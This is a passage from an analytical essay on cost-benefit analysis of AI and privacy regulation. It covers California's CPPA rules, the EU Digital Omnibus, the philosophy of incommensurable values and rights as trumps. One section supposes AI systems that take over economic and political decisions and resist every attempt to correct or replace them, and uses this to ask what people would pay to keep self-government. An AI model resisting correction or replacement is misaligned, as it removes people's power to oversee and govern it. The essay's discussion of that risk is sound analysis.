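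Neither side can learn much from this count about rules that agencies abandoned, because it includes only rules they issued. If officials drop an expensive proposal because they can't put a figure on its benefits, it never enters the data. Masur and Posner found that rules with no figure for benefits cost about $150 million on average, compared with $750 million for rules with figures for both costs and benefits. Agencies may work harder on the analysis when more money is at stake, or expensive rules without a benefit figure may rarely survive. Masur and Posner note that the rules without benefit figures were either fairly cheap or required by Congress, which fits both explanations.

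Masur and Posner found 48 rules for which agencies had produced incomplete figures for both costs and benefits, and in 44 of them the benefits still exceeded the costs. The missing benefits may still have affected how strict those rules were. The EPA expected its Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon emissions from power plants, to bring between $49 billion and $84 billion in net benefits by 2030, even though this estimate left out many effects of other pollutants. With those effects included, a stricter version might have had higher net benefits.

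Cost forecasts can also be wrong in either direction. OMB reports that researchers who checked old rules found both overestimates and underestimates of costs and benefits. Companies have a motive to exaggerate costs, and they often find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. But a developer that budgets for today's tests may find that next year's models take far longer to examine. The $500 million in the table is therefore less certain than it looks next to a blank entry.

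The largest costs of AI regulation may be missing from the table. A developer can report what it pays its testers, but nobody can list the useful products that small companies dropped because they couldn't afford the tests. The patients whom a delayed medical tool would have saved are as hard to identify as the people whom the testing rule would save from an attack. In the second section's example, the deaths from such a delay counted for 13 times as much as the rule's cost to developers.

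For AI rules, then, the bias favours whatever people can count, which does not always favour industry or deregulation. For the testing rule, people can count the engineers' time. The prevented disasters and the lost medical tools could each be worth many times more, but the first is a reason to adopt the rule and the second is a reason not to. An official who relies on the monetized total would be deciding based on what may be the smallest of the three effects.

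## What happens to privacy and equal treatment in an impact assessment

Agencies often have to write impact assessments even for rules that exist mainly to give people rights. California finished a set of such rules in September 2025, covering decisions made by software, privacy risk assessments, and cybersecurity audits. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) estimated that they would bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years. That sum consists entirely of cybercrime losses that companies would avoid, and includes no value for privacy or fair treatment.

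### The rights in California's rules

California voters created the agency in 2020, when they approved a ballot measure that strengthened the state's privacy law. The law orders the agency to let people opt out of automated decisions and find out how companies make them. The agency could therefore consider only how far these rights should reach, not whether people should have them.

*CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) describes the rights people have when a company uses software to make a "significant decision" about them. The company must tell them beforehand, let them opt out, and explain on request how it used the software in their case. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny loans and other financial services, housing, education, work or health care. The rules apply only if the software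 replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. For example, a tenant has these rights if a landlord's software rejects them and nobody reviews the result.

A company does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who understands the software's output and has the authority to change the decision. Companies can also refuse it for some decisions about hiring, work assignments and pay, as long as the software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. In its replies to comments, CPPA explained that an opt-out might not be feasible when an employer hires people to work the same day. The agency declined to extend the hiring exception to dismissals, because a business is unlikely to fire too many people in one day to handle opt-outs.

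Companies must also assess the privacy risk before using personal data in a way that makes that risk significant, and must have a yearly cybersecurity audit if their data use poses a significant security risk. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, and the agency is phasing in the audits until 2030.

### What the agency priced

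The agency published its first estimates in August 2024, before it formally proposed the rules. In CPPA's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, the first-year cost to about 52,000 businesses was $3.5 billion. Over ten years, costs would average about $1 billion a year and benefits $18.6 billion, according to the California Department of Finance (2024), which reviewed the assessment. The agency later narrowed the rules and revised its figures. The table sets the first-year costs of 2024 beside the ten-year totals for the final rules:

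| Part of the rules | First-year cost, 2024 draft | Ten-year cost, final rules | Ten-year monetized benefit, final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $3.4 billion | $282 billion, shared with risk assessments |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $621 million | Included in the line above |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $448 million | None |
| Updates to older privacy rules | $369 million | $328 million | None |
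| Total | $3.5 billion | $4.8 billion | $282 billion |

The final benefit total appears in CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, a form signed in August 2025, and in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), the economists the agency hired, wrote in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* that the "vast majority" of the expected benefits could not be quantified. These benefits are missing from the totals, but the economists spent about ten pages describing them. People would have more control over their personal information, know more about what companies do with it, and suffer less discrimination. The agency said it could not find the information to estimate these gains reliably. On the final form, it called the unquantified benefits much more significant than the unquantified costs, but gave no figure that would let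 a reader check this.

Consumers hardly appear in the monetized account of a consumer privacy rule. Companies both pay the $4.8 billion and avoid the $282 billion in losses. If audits and risk assessments return about $69 for every dollar spent on them, and the same group of businesses gets the money, it is hard to see why the state has to order them. Two possible reasons are that a company may not know how weak its security is and that one company's breach can expose another. But the stronger reason for a privacy law is that companies lack sufficient motive to prevent harm to their customers, and the agency put no money value on that harm.

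### The automated-decision part taken alone

The rules passed the test as a package. American guidance recommends assessing each addition separately. Assessed that way, the part on automated decisions costs $448 million and has no monetized benefit, so removing it would raise the package's monetized net benefit by that amount. Removing almost any right that makes companies do more work without reducing cybercrime would also raise the monetized net benefit.

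The agency could not have removed this part, because the law required it. But the missing benefit still affected the choice between a weak version and a strong one. In 2024 the agency considered a weaker version of the automated-decision rules, which would have cut their first-year cost from between $358 million and $1.4 billion to between $286 million and $1.1 billion. It rejected this version because the weaker rules would serve the law's purpose less well. It also considered a stricter version of the whole package, but lacked the information to estimate any additional benefits. The final form therefore lists the stricter package with a cost of $19.6 billion and a benefit of $186 billion, the same benefit the agency had first estimated for its own draft. A stricter version that costs more will always look worse if the assessment never counts a benefit from the extra protection.

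Break-even analysis would have been more useful to officials than a blank. Spread over ten years, the $448 million cost is about $45 million a year, or $1.15 for each of California's roughly 39 million residents. Officials could have considered whether the power to refuse an automated decision, and to learn the reasons for one, is worth that much a year to an average person. Alternatively, if a wrongful rejection for a job or a flat costs someone $10,000, the rules would cover their cost by preventing about 4,500 such rejections a year. Neither calculation puts a price on equal treatment itself, which may not be possible.

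### The Chamber of Commerce's critique

The California Chamber of Commerce hired two consultants to check the 2024 assessment. Genest and Williams (2024) concluded in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* that the rules would probably cause a net loss. Their best-known objection is to how the agency's economists projected cybercrime.

The economists calculated a benefit of $66.3 billion for 2036. They projected that California businesses would report $105.2 billion in cybercrime losses that year, and multiplied this by five on the assumption that victims report only 20 percent of losses. They then assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6 percent of the total.

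Genest and Williams say the first step contains an arithmetic error. The economists calculated a yearly growth rate by dividing the total percentage increase between 2016 and 2023 by the number of years, then compounded that rate into the future. A rate calculated this way is too high to compound. Losses from corporate data breaches, for example, rose about 6.3-fold over the seven years, which is 30 percent a year with compounding. The economists used 66 percent, which would have produced a 35-fold rise over the same period. By 2036, losses would grow 30-fold from their 2023 level at the lower rate and more than 700-fold at the higher one.

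The consultants are right on this point. Using their growth rates lowers the 2036 figure for reported losses from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. They put the corrected benefit for that year at $6.7 billion, but applying the same remaining steps to $9.2 billion gives $5.8 billion.

The correction removes about nine-tenths of the benefit, but what remains still exceeds the expected cost of the rules. Even without multiplying for unreported crime, 12.6 percent of $9.2 billion is about $1.2 billion, and the agency expected the rules to cost less than $1 billion a year once they were running.

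The more damaging objection is to the 12.6 percent, the share of losses the audits are assumed to prevent (*r* in the break-even formula). The agency's economists took it from an IBM report on data breaches. According to Genest and Williams, IBM compared organizations by their shortage of security staff, the complexity of their systems and their failure to comply with regulations. None of these comparisons measures the effect of a state-ordered audit. One study in the assessment's bibliography found no evidence that strong cybersecurity auditing led to fewer successful attacks. If the audits prevented 1 percent of losses instead of 12.6 percent, the corrected benefit in 2036 would be under $500 million, even with the multiplier.

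The consultants also thought the cost estimates were too low. The assessment counted only businesses with employees in California, and its labor costs left out health insurance, pensions and other benefits, which add 30 percent or more to wages. For automated decisions, it included the cost of changing websites but not of running a separate human process for everyone who opts out. Genest and Williams also suggested that slowing the use of AI even slightly could cost the state tens of billions of dollars a year. That claim is much weaker than their point about the human process, because companies would have to staff that process, but the consultants did not show that the rules would slow the use of AI.

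The draft required companies to weigh privacy risks against benefits before using data in some ways. The consultants objected that this would block medical research, because a drug's eventual benefit is highly uncertain while the small risk of a data breach can be calculated. A company's analysis can undervalue research because the benefits are hard to measure, just as a government's can undervalue privacy, which is the more usual worry.

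CalChamber (2025) supported the goal of protecting privacy but objected that the draft went beyond the agency's powers and intruded on the work of the legislature and governor. Francis and Gluck note that the agency denied exceeding its powers. The agency also disagreed with commenters who said the opt-out would be costly and unworkable for employers.

The agency does not appear to have accepted the correction to the growth rates. Its estimate for the final year of the projection rose from $66.3 billion in 2036 to $111 billion in 2037, an increase of 67 percent. At the consultants' rates, no type of cybercrime grows by much more than 30 percent a year. In its review, the California Department of Finance had generally accepted the agency's method and did not list the growth of cybercrime as an exception. It did ask why the assessment projected that investment across the state would rise by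 nearly 36 percent by 2036. Behnke and colleagues had attributed the recovery in investment to the savings from reduced cybercrime.

### What the narrowing removed

The CPPA published a narrower draft in May 2025 and adopted it in July without further substantive changes. In its final statement, the agency reported that the ten-year cost had fallen from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

Part of this fall came from a change in accounting. The agency noted that existing law requires reasonable security, so all businesses should already be using a recognized security framework, and it cut its estimate of the hours needed for every audit by 30 percent. That may be a fair baseline for costs. But if companies already do much of what the law requires, the audits will also prevent less cybercrime, and the agency did not say that it had lowered its estimate of the benefits to match. Genest and Williams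 had complained of the same inconsistency in the 2024 figures for risk assessments.

The agency saved more by requiring less documentation in risk assessments and by simplifying the audits, which it expected to take 25 percent fewer hours. The most important loss of protection was in the part on automated decisions. The earlier draft covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the final rules cover software only if no human is properly involved. The agency estimated that 10 percent of the covered businesses, or 5,233 firms, would have to comply.

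EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) illustrates the difference with a landlord who relies mainly on a computer-generated score to accept or reject tenants. The earlier draft protected those tenants, but under the final rules they have no right to opt out if the landlord knows how to interpret the score, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently.

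EPIC, a privacy group, lists several other losses:

- Decisions about insurance, criminal justice and essential goods no longer count as significant.
- The rules cover decisions to provide or deny a service but no longer "access to" it, so EPIC thinks a company could use software to set a price that people can't afford without triggering these rights.
- Companies no longer need a risk assessment to profile their own customers for advertising.
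- Profiling in public places requires one only in sensitive locations such as clinics, shelters and places of worship.

The agency also weakened some protections against discrimination. To use certain exceptions to the opt-out, companies would have had to evaluate their software for discrimination and adopt policies and training to prevent it. Now they only have to ensure that the software does not unlawfully discriminate, which is harder to know without an evaluation. The agency deleted similar safeguards for software that identifies or profiles people by their bodies.

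Its most frequent explanation was that a change would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It also wanted to bring the rules closer to those of other jurisdictions and focus on decisions made without human involvement, which it considered riskier. It said it might revisit the threshold later. EPIC blames pressure from industry lobbyists and Governor Gavin Newsom.

One reason to narrow the definition was that the old wording could have covered calculators and spreadsheets, as Francis and Gluck point out. But the agency could have exempted these by name, as it eventually did, without excluding the landlord's score. Francis and Gluck also think the final standard for human involvement is fairly demanding, but EPIC expects companies to exempt themselves by declaring that a human is involved, as it says they have done under a similar New York City law on hiring software. California's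 civil rights rules also protect job applicants, even when a human makes the final choice.

The impact assessment could not help the agency decide whether the narrowing was worthwhile, because it recorded billions of dollars in savings for companies but no loss for the tenants and job applicants who would no longer have the new rights. In a smaller example, the agency dropped a requirement that companies tell people they can complain to the state about suspected violations of their privacy rights. Removing that notice and one other duty saved more than $51.6 million, but the agency gave no figure for the people who would never learn that they could complain.

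The monetized benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion even as the protections shrank, mostly because the two estimates cover different years. The first covered 2027 to 2036, and the second covers 2028 to 2037. Dropping 2027 removes $1.5 billion and including 2037 adds $111 billion, which would bring the total to about $296 billion. The slower introduction of audits could explain why the second estimate is lower than that. The increase is therefore not evidence that the final rules protect anyone better than the draft.

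The dates also make the comparison with the alternatives misleading. On the final form, the less strict alternative costs $7.8 billion and brings $60.1 billion in benefits, so it appears to cost more than the final rules and achieve less. The agency seems to have updated the figures for its own rules but kept the 2024 figures for the alternatives.

### Dignity in the prison-rape rule

In 2012, the US Justice Department issued national standards to prevent sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities. It expected them to cost about $470 million a year. It valued preventing the most serious kind of abuse at about $310,000 for each adult victim and $675,000 for each juvenile, based on what people would pay to avoid such crimes.

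The department did not know how many assaults the standards would prevent, so it used a break-even analysis. It valued preventing one of the most serious cases at $310,000, so preventing about 1,500 of them a year would cover the cost. The department estimated that more than 200,000 people a year suffered some form of sexual abuse in custody. It also named equity, human dignity and fairness as benefits it could not price. In a 2011 order, President Obama had invited agencies to consider such values.

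The Justice Department put a dollar value on the harm its rule was meant to prevent, whereas California put one on a different harm that was easier to measure. Preventing a small number of assaults would justify the cost of the department's rule, so the case for the rule did not depend on dignity. Dignity matters more for individual provisions, such as limits on searches by guards of the opposite sex. These limits may prevent some abuse, but much of their value lies in sparing people humiliation.

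In *Dignity as a Value in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014), the legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky argued that agencies should describe the dignity at stake in specific terms instead of pricing it by what people would pay for it. California's agency would then need more than a general sentence about less discrimination. It would have to describe, for example, a tenant who was rejected because of a score and cannot learn why, and explain which versions of the rules would help her. Officials could then compare the versions by whom they protect. They would still have to decide how much cost that protection justifies, and careful officials could disagree.

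### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission faced a similar choice in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to postpone and simplify parts of the EU's AI Act. The package would postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring and lending. The Commission published a staff paper instead of a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were targeted and technical.

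The Commission said that its wider digital package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It discussed fundamental rights qualitatively and maintained that Europe's high standards would remain, but it did not estimate what people would lose if companies used high-risk systems for longer without the new safeguards. The technical standards that companies needed were late, which gave the Commission a practical reason for delay, since rules that nobody knows how to follow may protect few people. This reasoning implies that the loss would be small, and the Commission could have supported it by estimating how many people companies would assess with these systems in the meantime.

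The proposal also put privacy and equal treatment in conflict. It would have let more companies process sensitive data, such as information about ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias in their systems. It is hard for a company to check whether its software treats ethnic groups equally without knowing who belongs to which group, but people may reasonably object to the company having that information. Knowing how many euros the proposal would save does not help in choosing between the two.

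## Values that cannot be put on one scale

California's privacy agency said it lacked the information to put a money value on fair treatment, which suggests that better data might have produced one. Many philosophers think some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them, so no amount of data would be enough. This claim is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that a value is hard to measure, or the stronger claim that two options cannot be compared at all.

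### Measuring, pricing and ranking

A value can be hard to measure even when its unit is clear. In 1800 nobody could measure the deepest ocean trench, but its depth was still a number of metres. Similarly, nobody knows how many deaths an AI testing rule would prevent, but we would count them in the same unit as deaths from car crashes.

The philosopher Ruth Chang reserves the word "incommensurable" for values that have no common unit, meaning that no scale can measure how much more one is worth than the other. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives the example of claiming that the fairness of a progressive tax is three times as valuable as the pleasure of eating blueberry pie. The claim sounds absurd, and more research on taxes or pie would not help. Cost-benefit analysis measures everything in dollars, so it can't be fully accurate if some values lack a common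 unit. Aristotle doubted that money could measure all values, though he hinted that it might do so well enough for practical purposes.

We can rank things without a common unit. The idea of incommensurability comes from Greek geometry, where the Pythagoreans discovered that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. The diagonal is still obviously longer. Similarly, we can know that freeing an innocent prisoner matters more than sparing an official one form without knowing how much more.

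Always ranking one value above another doesn't settle every conflict. Mather (2002), in *Law-making and Incommensurability*, imagines a constitution that always puts free speech ahead of economic growth. Even if it also put free speech ahead of privacy, a judge would still have no rule for cases where free speech conflicts with growth and privacy together.

Two options are incomparable only if we can't say anything positive about how they compare. In her 1997 *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, Chang argues that every comparison must be made in some respect. Cheese is clearly better than chalk as a housewarming gift, for example, even though people say the two can't be compared. So someone who says that safety and liberty can't be compared has to specify the respect and show that the comparison fails in that respect.

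Philosophers also use "incommensurable" in other ways. Isaiah Berlin applied it to values that people can't fully achieve at the same time, such as justice and mercy. Others apply it to values so important that no amount of a lesser value could outweigh them, or to losses that a gain elsewhere can't make up for. In Chang's example of such a loss, you take a thrilling job in a city far from your friends. You may be right to take it, but exciting work doesn't replace the friendships. A net benefit figure doesn't show losses of this kind, because the analyst subtracts them from the gains and reports only the difference.

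### The small-improvement argument

Suppose an agency can afford one of two programmes. The first would give 50,000 job applicants a year a human review after software rejects them. The second would prevent ten deaths a year in house fires. Officials study both and can't conclude that either is better. One might think that the programmes must then be equally good, but philosophers use the small-improvement argument to rule that out:

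1. Neither programme is better than the other.
2. Someone finds a way to run the review programme for $10 less a year, which makes it slightly better than it was.
3. The cheaper review programme is still not better than the fire programme, because $10 doesn't settle a question like this.
4. If the original programmes had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other, so $10 would have settled the question.
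5. The original programmes were therefore not equal.

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't allow this result. At $13 million per statistical life, the fire programme is worth $130 million. A review programme with the same cost and value ranks equal to it, and one that costs $10 less ranks higher.

*Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* (Herlitz 2025) applies the argument to health care. If no kind of benefit takes absolute priority over another, a single scale implies that curing some number of headaches is exactly as good as saving a life. Curing that many headaches and saving a dollar would then be better than saving a life, which is hard to believe. Herlitz calls options "incommensurable in value" when we can't determine that one is better or that they are equally good. This is a stronger condition than lacking a common unit, because it also means we can't rank the options.

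The first step is the easiest to attack, because one programme may be better without the officials being able to see it. The philosopher Donald Regan defends the view that of any two things, one is always better or they are exactly equal. If he is right, there is a precise point at which the review programme becomes better than the fire programme, and we don't know where it is. The small-improvement argument can't refute this, because the officials would feel exactly as they do now if such a point existed and they couldn't see it. But if they knew everything about what both programmes would do and still couldn't decide, it is difficult to say what further fact they would be missing.

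### Parity or vagueness

Chang thinks "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover all the ways two things can compare, because they can also be "on a par". Two programmes on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Chang's 2002 article *The Possibility of Parity* argues for this fourth relation through a series of small steps. Applied to the two programmes, the argument would start with a fire programme that prevents only one death a century. That is plainly worse than the review programme, so the two are comparable. We then improve the fire programme a little at a time until it prevents ten deaths a year. No single small improvement could make two comparable things incomparable, so the final version must still be comparable with the review programme. If it isn't better, worse or equal, the two must be related in a fourth way.

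But similar reasoning can prove that nobody is bald. If losing one hair never makes a man bald, he could lose every hair without becoming bald. The reasoning goes wrong because "bald" is vague. The philosopher John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague too, and that this explains the hard cases without a fourth relation.

Herlitz also uses baldness to explain vagueness. Alan and Bob are losing their hair in similar patterns, and Alan is definitely balder than Bob. Charles is bald in a completely different way, so there may be no fact about whether he is balder than either of them. Giving Charles one more hair wouldn't settle the question. Likewise, on Broome's view, it may be neither true nor false that the review programme is better, and saving $10 doesn't change that.

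If Broome is right, a government can get an answer by making its standard more precise, as a legislature does when it sets adulthood at 18. If Chang is right, the officials already have a complete answer, which is that the programmes are on a par. This matters to her because she thinks we can probably justify a choice only if the options are comparable. If options on a par count as comparable, hard choices can be justified more often than people who see incomparability everywhere suppose.

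For a single decision, the dispute makes little practical difference. Mather argues that lawmakers can treat rough equality like exact equality, since either option is acceptable. That advice becomes risky over a series of decisions. Suppose the agency replaces the cheaper review programme with the fire programme, and a year later replaces the fire programme with the original review programme. Neither replacement was a change for the worse, but the agency now pays $10 more for the same reviews. If the fire programme and the original review programme had been exactly equal in value, the first replacement would have been a change for the worse, and the agency would have had a reason to keep the cheaper programme.

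### Can money still guide policy?

In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) makes an influential case against using one scale in law. He argues that the ways we value things do not reduce to one larger value and, separately, that we do not assess human goods along a single metric. As Mather quotes him, goods are incommensurable if a single metric would do "violence to our considered judgments" about what they are like. His examples include pristine beaches, love relationships and civil rights, and he concludes that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong way to value them.

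The objection is that even the best possible price can misdescribe the thing it is put on. Chang gives the example of a parent who puts a child and a beach holiday on one scale. This parent should feel the same kind of loss if either disappears, only more of it for the child. Most of us think such a parent has misunderstood what a child is.

Craswell (1998), in *Incommensurability, welfare economics, and the law*, replies that every description leaves something out, and that an omission matters only if it undermines the reason for a decision. His example is a proposed dam that would flood a beautiful mountain gorge. We could rank the gorge and cheaper electricity alphabetically, but that ranking would be irrelevant to whether the government should build the dam. To Craswell, two options are incommensurable if no scale both ranks them and justifies choosing the higher one. Critics of economics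 must therefore show that the economist's scale fails to justify the decision about the dam, and it isn't enough to point out that a dollar figure doesn't capture the gorge's beauty.

Craswell also complains that critics borrow their arguments from philosophers who write about individual choice. Someone deciding between careers in law and philosophy can choose one even without a scale that justifies the choice. But a government deciding about a dam imposes its choice on other people, some of whom gain while others lose. Economists already admit that they have no agreed way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Craswell finds most alternatives that critics might offer either unsound or too undeveloped to judge.

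That is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to abolish cost-benefit analysis, but a weak defence of the method. *Dangers of Monetary Commensurability* (Huang 1998) reports a discussion in which Craswell himself couldn't strongly defend the test of whether winners could compensate losers. In the same discussion, Alan Strudler questioned whether critics had to offer an alternative, since there may be no single correct procedure for making policy. He seems right, because critics can show that a method is flawed without having a better one.

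Adler (1998), in *Incommensurability and cost-benefit analysis*, concedes more, agreeing that a project isn't morally better just because its monetized benefits exceed its costs. In one of his examples, a polluting device produces reddish sunsets that rich people admire from a distance, but gives its poor neighbours lung trouble. The rich would pay a lot for the sunsets, and the poor would accept a moderate sum for their discomfort, so the project passes a cost-benefit test even though it makes people worse off overall.

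Adler nevertheless defends the test as a procedure for agencies. Officials don't know everything that morality requires, and some pursue their own aims, so it may be better to give them a method that others can check. He and the legal scholar Eric Posner argue that monetized analysis is a reasonable guide to overall well-being when an extra dollar does about as much good for the winners as for the losers. Adler uses dollars rather than some other good as the measure because money helps people get almost anything they want, and many of the things that make life go well already have market prices.

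Incommensurability doesn't automatically defeat Adler's defence, because a procedure can be useful without being perfectly accurate. He says that even true incomparability is no reason in itself to stop using a scale. If neither of two programmes is better, an agency that chooses by the dollar total won't have picked the worse one. But officials may mistake the total for proof that their choice was better.

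According to Huang, Adler allows one possible exception. Perhaps people can't be proper parents or friends, or feel awe at a mountain, unless they believe that such things have no price. If official pricing weakened that belief, it could damage the relationships and experiences it was supposed to measure. Huang describes experiments with a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. Economics students were about 17 percentage points more likely than other students to betray their partner, but the difference almost disappeared when players could exchange promises beforehand. As Huang notes, however, economics students also learn to assume that people are self-interested, so the experiments can't show that exposure to pricing caused the difference.

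### Herlitz's two responses

Herlitz asks what analysts should do if some of their options really can't be ranked. He compares two medical technologies. P extends a patient's life by ten years, and Q extends it by eight. Both also improve the patient's quality of life for eight years, P by 0.2 a year and Q by 0.5, on a scale where 1 is full health. The table adds a slightly worse version of Q:

| Technology | Gain in quality | Extra years of life | Total on the standard scale |
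|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Q, worse version | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The standard scale counts quality-adjusted life-years, treating one unit of quality gain as equal to one extra year of life. Suppose we instead count each unit of quality gain as *w* extra years. P is then worth 10 + 1.6*w*, and Q is worth 8 + 4*w*, so Q is better than P if *w* is above 0.83 and worse if it is below. If reasonable people could put *w* anywhere between 0.7 and 1.2, neither technology is definitely better, although Q is better than its worse version whatever *w* is.

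One response is for analysts to report quality and length of life separately. The agency would then reject an option only if another was clearly better at the same cost. It could also set a separate target for each, for example by funding any treatment that adds either one year of life or 1.5 units of quality per $30,000.

Herlitz's main objection is that value can be lost when several officials choose separately. Suppose one office chooses between the original review programme and the fire programme, while another chooses between the cheaper review programme and the fire programme. The first picks the original review programme and the second picks the fire programme. Neither has made a mistake, but if each had picked its other option, the government would have had one review programme and one fire programme for $10 less. If this happened a thousand times, the government would lose $10,000.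 Herlitz also worries that prejudice will have more influence when the official criteria leave several options open.

The other response is to keep a single scale and accept that it is partly artificial. The agency would choose a scale that preserves every definite ranking, such as Q over its worse version, and settles the remaining cases one way or the other. This prevents the loss of value. If the scale ranks the original review programme at least as high as the fire programme, it must rank the cheaper version above both, so the second office could no longer choose the fire programme.

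But the agency now favours Q over P only because it needed a complete scale. Someone else could set *w* at 0.8, respect all the same definite rankings, and favour P. Herlitz sees nothing in the values themselves that makes one of these scales correct. Better surveys can reduce ordinary measurement errors but can't remove this one, because any complete scale will rank options that have no ranking.

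Herlitz finds both responses problematic, though the second looks less troubling if officials choose the scale openly. Governments often need to draw a precise line where no natural one exists, as with the age of adulthood. An agency can also publish results for several values of *w*, so that readers see which rankings depend on its choice, though few analyses do this. The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments* describes an essay in which Adam Finkel of the University of Pennsylvania Law School discusses 65 value-laden decisions that go into policy analysis, with at least one alternative for each. Brian Mannix of George Washington University instead sees cost-benefit analysis as a largely objective way to find out what the public values. A survey could give Mannix an average for *w*, but if respondents have no exact *w* in mind, the precision comes from the survey's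 designers.

### What would people pay to govern themselves?

An analyst can value the deaths from an AI disaster using the standard value of a statistical life. But people could lose control of AI systems without anyone dying. The systems might run the economy well, keep everyone fed and healthy, and resist every attempt to correct or replace them. An analyst who counted only deaths, injuries and economic output might record this as a gain, even though people would have lost the power to govern themselves.

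To include self-government in a cost-benefit analysis, an economist would ask what people would pay to keep it. That question makes sense for a clean river, because a household that would pay $50 for one gives up $50 worth of other things, and those things cost the same whether or not the river is clean. Self-government is different because people use it to decide what money can buy. Through their governments, they settle who owns what, how much tax they owe, and whether anyone may buy a kidney or a vote. If AI systems took over those decisions, the systems would determine what people could buy with their money.

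People can still give up $50 today to make loss of control a little less likely, because today's dollars work normally. It is much harder to say what payment they would accept for losing control. Someone might ask for $10 million, but afterwards nobody could make the AI systems honour the debt, or protect the property that the money bought. Yet if people are entitled to govern themselves, economists ought to measure what they would accept, so the usual method fails in the form that suits this case.

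Individual payments are also a poor guide to the value of a power that people hold together. Suppose each of 160 million voters would sell their vote for $100, since one vote almost never decides an election. The total is $16 billion, but nobody would conclude that control of the American government is worth only that much. The analyst could weight the answers so that rich people didn't count for more, but that would be close to holding a vote.

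Economists can reply that every budget implicitly puts a price on such things. Suppose Congress spends $200 million a year to lower the yearly chance of losing control by 1 in 100,000, then refuses to spend another $200 million to lower it by a further 1 in a million. Congress has apparently valued avoiding the loss at between $20 trillion and $200 trillion.

The reply is right that refusing to name a price doesn't remove the tradeoff. No country spends all its income on preventing coups, so every country accepts some risk of one. But the implied price depends on what Congress believed about the probabilities. If its members thought the first measure lowered the chance by 1 in 1,000, the same vote implies a value of at least $200 billion, a hundredth of the earlier minimum. We can't infer from the vote which belief they held, and they may not have agreed on one.

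A price inferred from one decision may not apply to another. Walasek and Brown (2023) propose that people compare options against their goals at the time, without converting everything into a common currency. If legislators do the same, the price implied by a vote on election security may be a poor guide to how they value control over AI.

The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Huang quotes, argues that under standard assumptions people can trade small changes in what they have against money, but it doesn't follow that everything has a price. Parents can refuse to sell a child for any sum without contradicting economic theory. Huang adds that the same parents would probably pay a kidnapper everything they own to get the child back. A citizen can likewise pay $100 a year in taxes to make loss of control slightly less likely, yet refuse any offer to give up self-government altogether. The $100 is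 evidence of how much the citizen values the small reduction in risk. Scaling it up to a price for the whole loss assumes that accepting a small risk and giving up self-government are the same kind of choice.

An implied price also fails Craswell's test, because it describes a legislature's choice without justifying it. Legislators who spent too little on preventing coups last year have no reason to repeat the mistake, and they can correct it as long as they remain in power. After a permanent loss of control, nobody could correct a budget that had put too low a price on that danger.

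Officials can still compare measures that serve the same purpose. If one measure lowers the chance of losing control ten times as much per dollar as another, they should fund it first, whatever self-government is worth. They have to weigh self-government against other values only when they choose between purposes, such as whether to spend the next $200 million on AI safety or on hospitals.

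## The right not to be endangered and the right not to be regulated

A legislature that chooses between AI safety and hospitals is still asking which will do more good. A right is supposed to hold regardless of the answer. With AI, the people at risk can claim a right not to be endangered, and developers can claim a right not to be regulated.

### Rights as trumps

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known account of why rights are special, distinguishing them from collective goals such as economic efficiency. Officials who pursue a goal may give one person less if doing so produces more for the community overall. A right belongs to a particular person, and it is a reason to protect her even when doing so serves no other political aim and sets some other aim back. Dworkin called such rights "political trumps held by individuals" (quoted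 in McDonald 2020, *Can Serious Rights Be Taken Seriously?*).

Lowering the country's average risk of an AI disaster is a goal in this sense, while a resident who says that a developer must not endanger her is claiming a right. Dworkin's distinction classifies her claim but doesn't show that it is valid. If she has no such right, safety is only a goal, and a developer's right to publish trumps it. If she does, both sides hold trumps, and the metaphor gives no way to decide between them. The developer could be a large company, since Dworkin allowed that corporations can have rights.

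Dworkin did not think that a right always prevails. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Dworkin on taking rights seriously*, he would let a government infringe a right to avoid a disaster, or when respecting it would cost a great deal. The notes question how anyone could decide that the cost is high enough without comparing society's interests with the individual's, the comparison that rights were supposed to rule out. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink, 2024) describes a more modest view, that rights supply important reasons that often, but not always, settle a debate. This view is easier to believe, but officials must still work out when other considerations outweigh a right.

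### Kelman and the economists

In 1981, Steven Kelman, a Harvard scholar then working at the Federal Trade Commission, used this kind of thinking to criticize cost-benefit analysis. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he argued that economists had adopted utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most satisfaction, apparently without noticing that most moral philosophers reject it.

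One of Kelman's examples is an old man in Nazi Germany who wonders whether to speak out against Hitler. He would lose his pension, and nobody would listen to him. The costs exceed the benefits, so on a utilitarian calculation it would be wrong for him to speak. An economist might want to add the satisfaction he would get from doing the right thing. Kelman answers that this is circular, because the man is supposed to use the calculation to find out whether speaking out is right. In another example, the police frame an innocent man for theft and nobody ever finds out. His punishment deters so many thieves that total suffering falls. Most of us would still disapprove of the framing, even though it is right on a utilitarian calculation.

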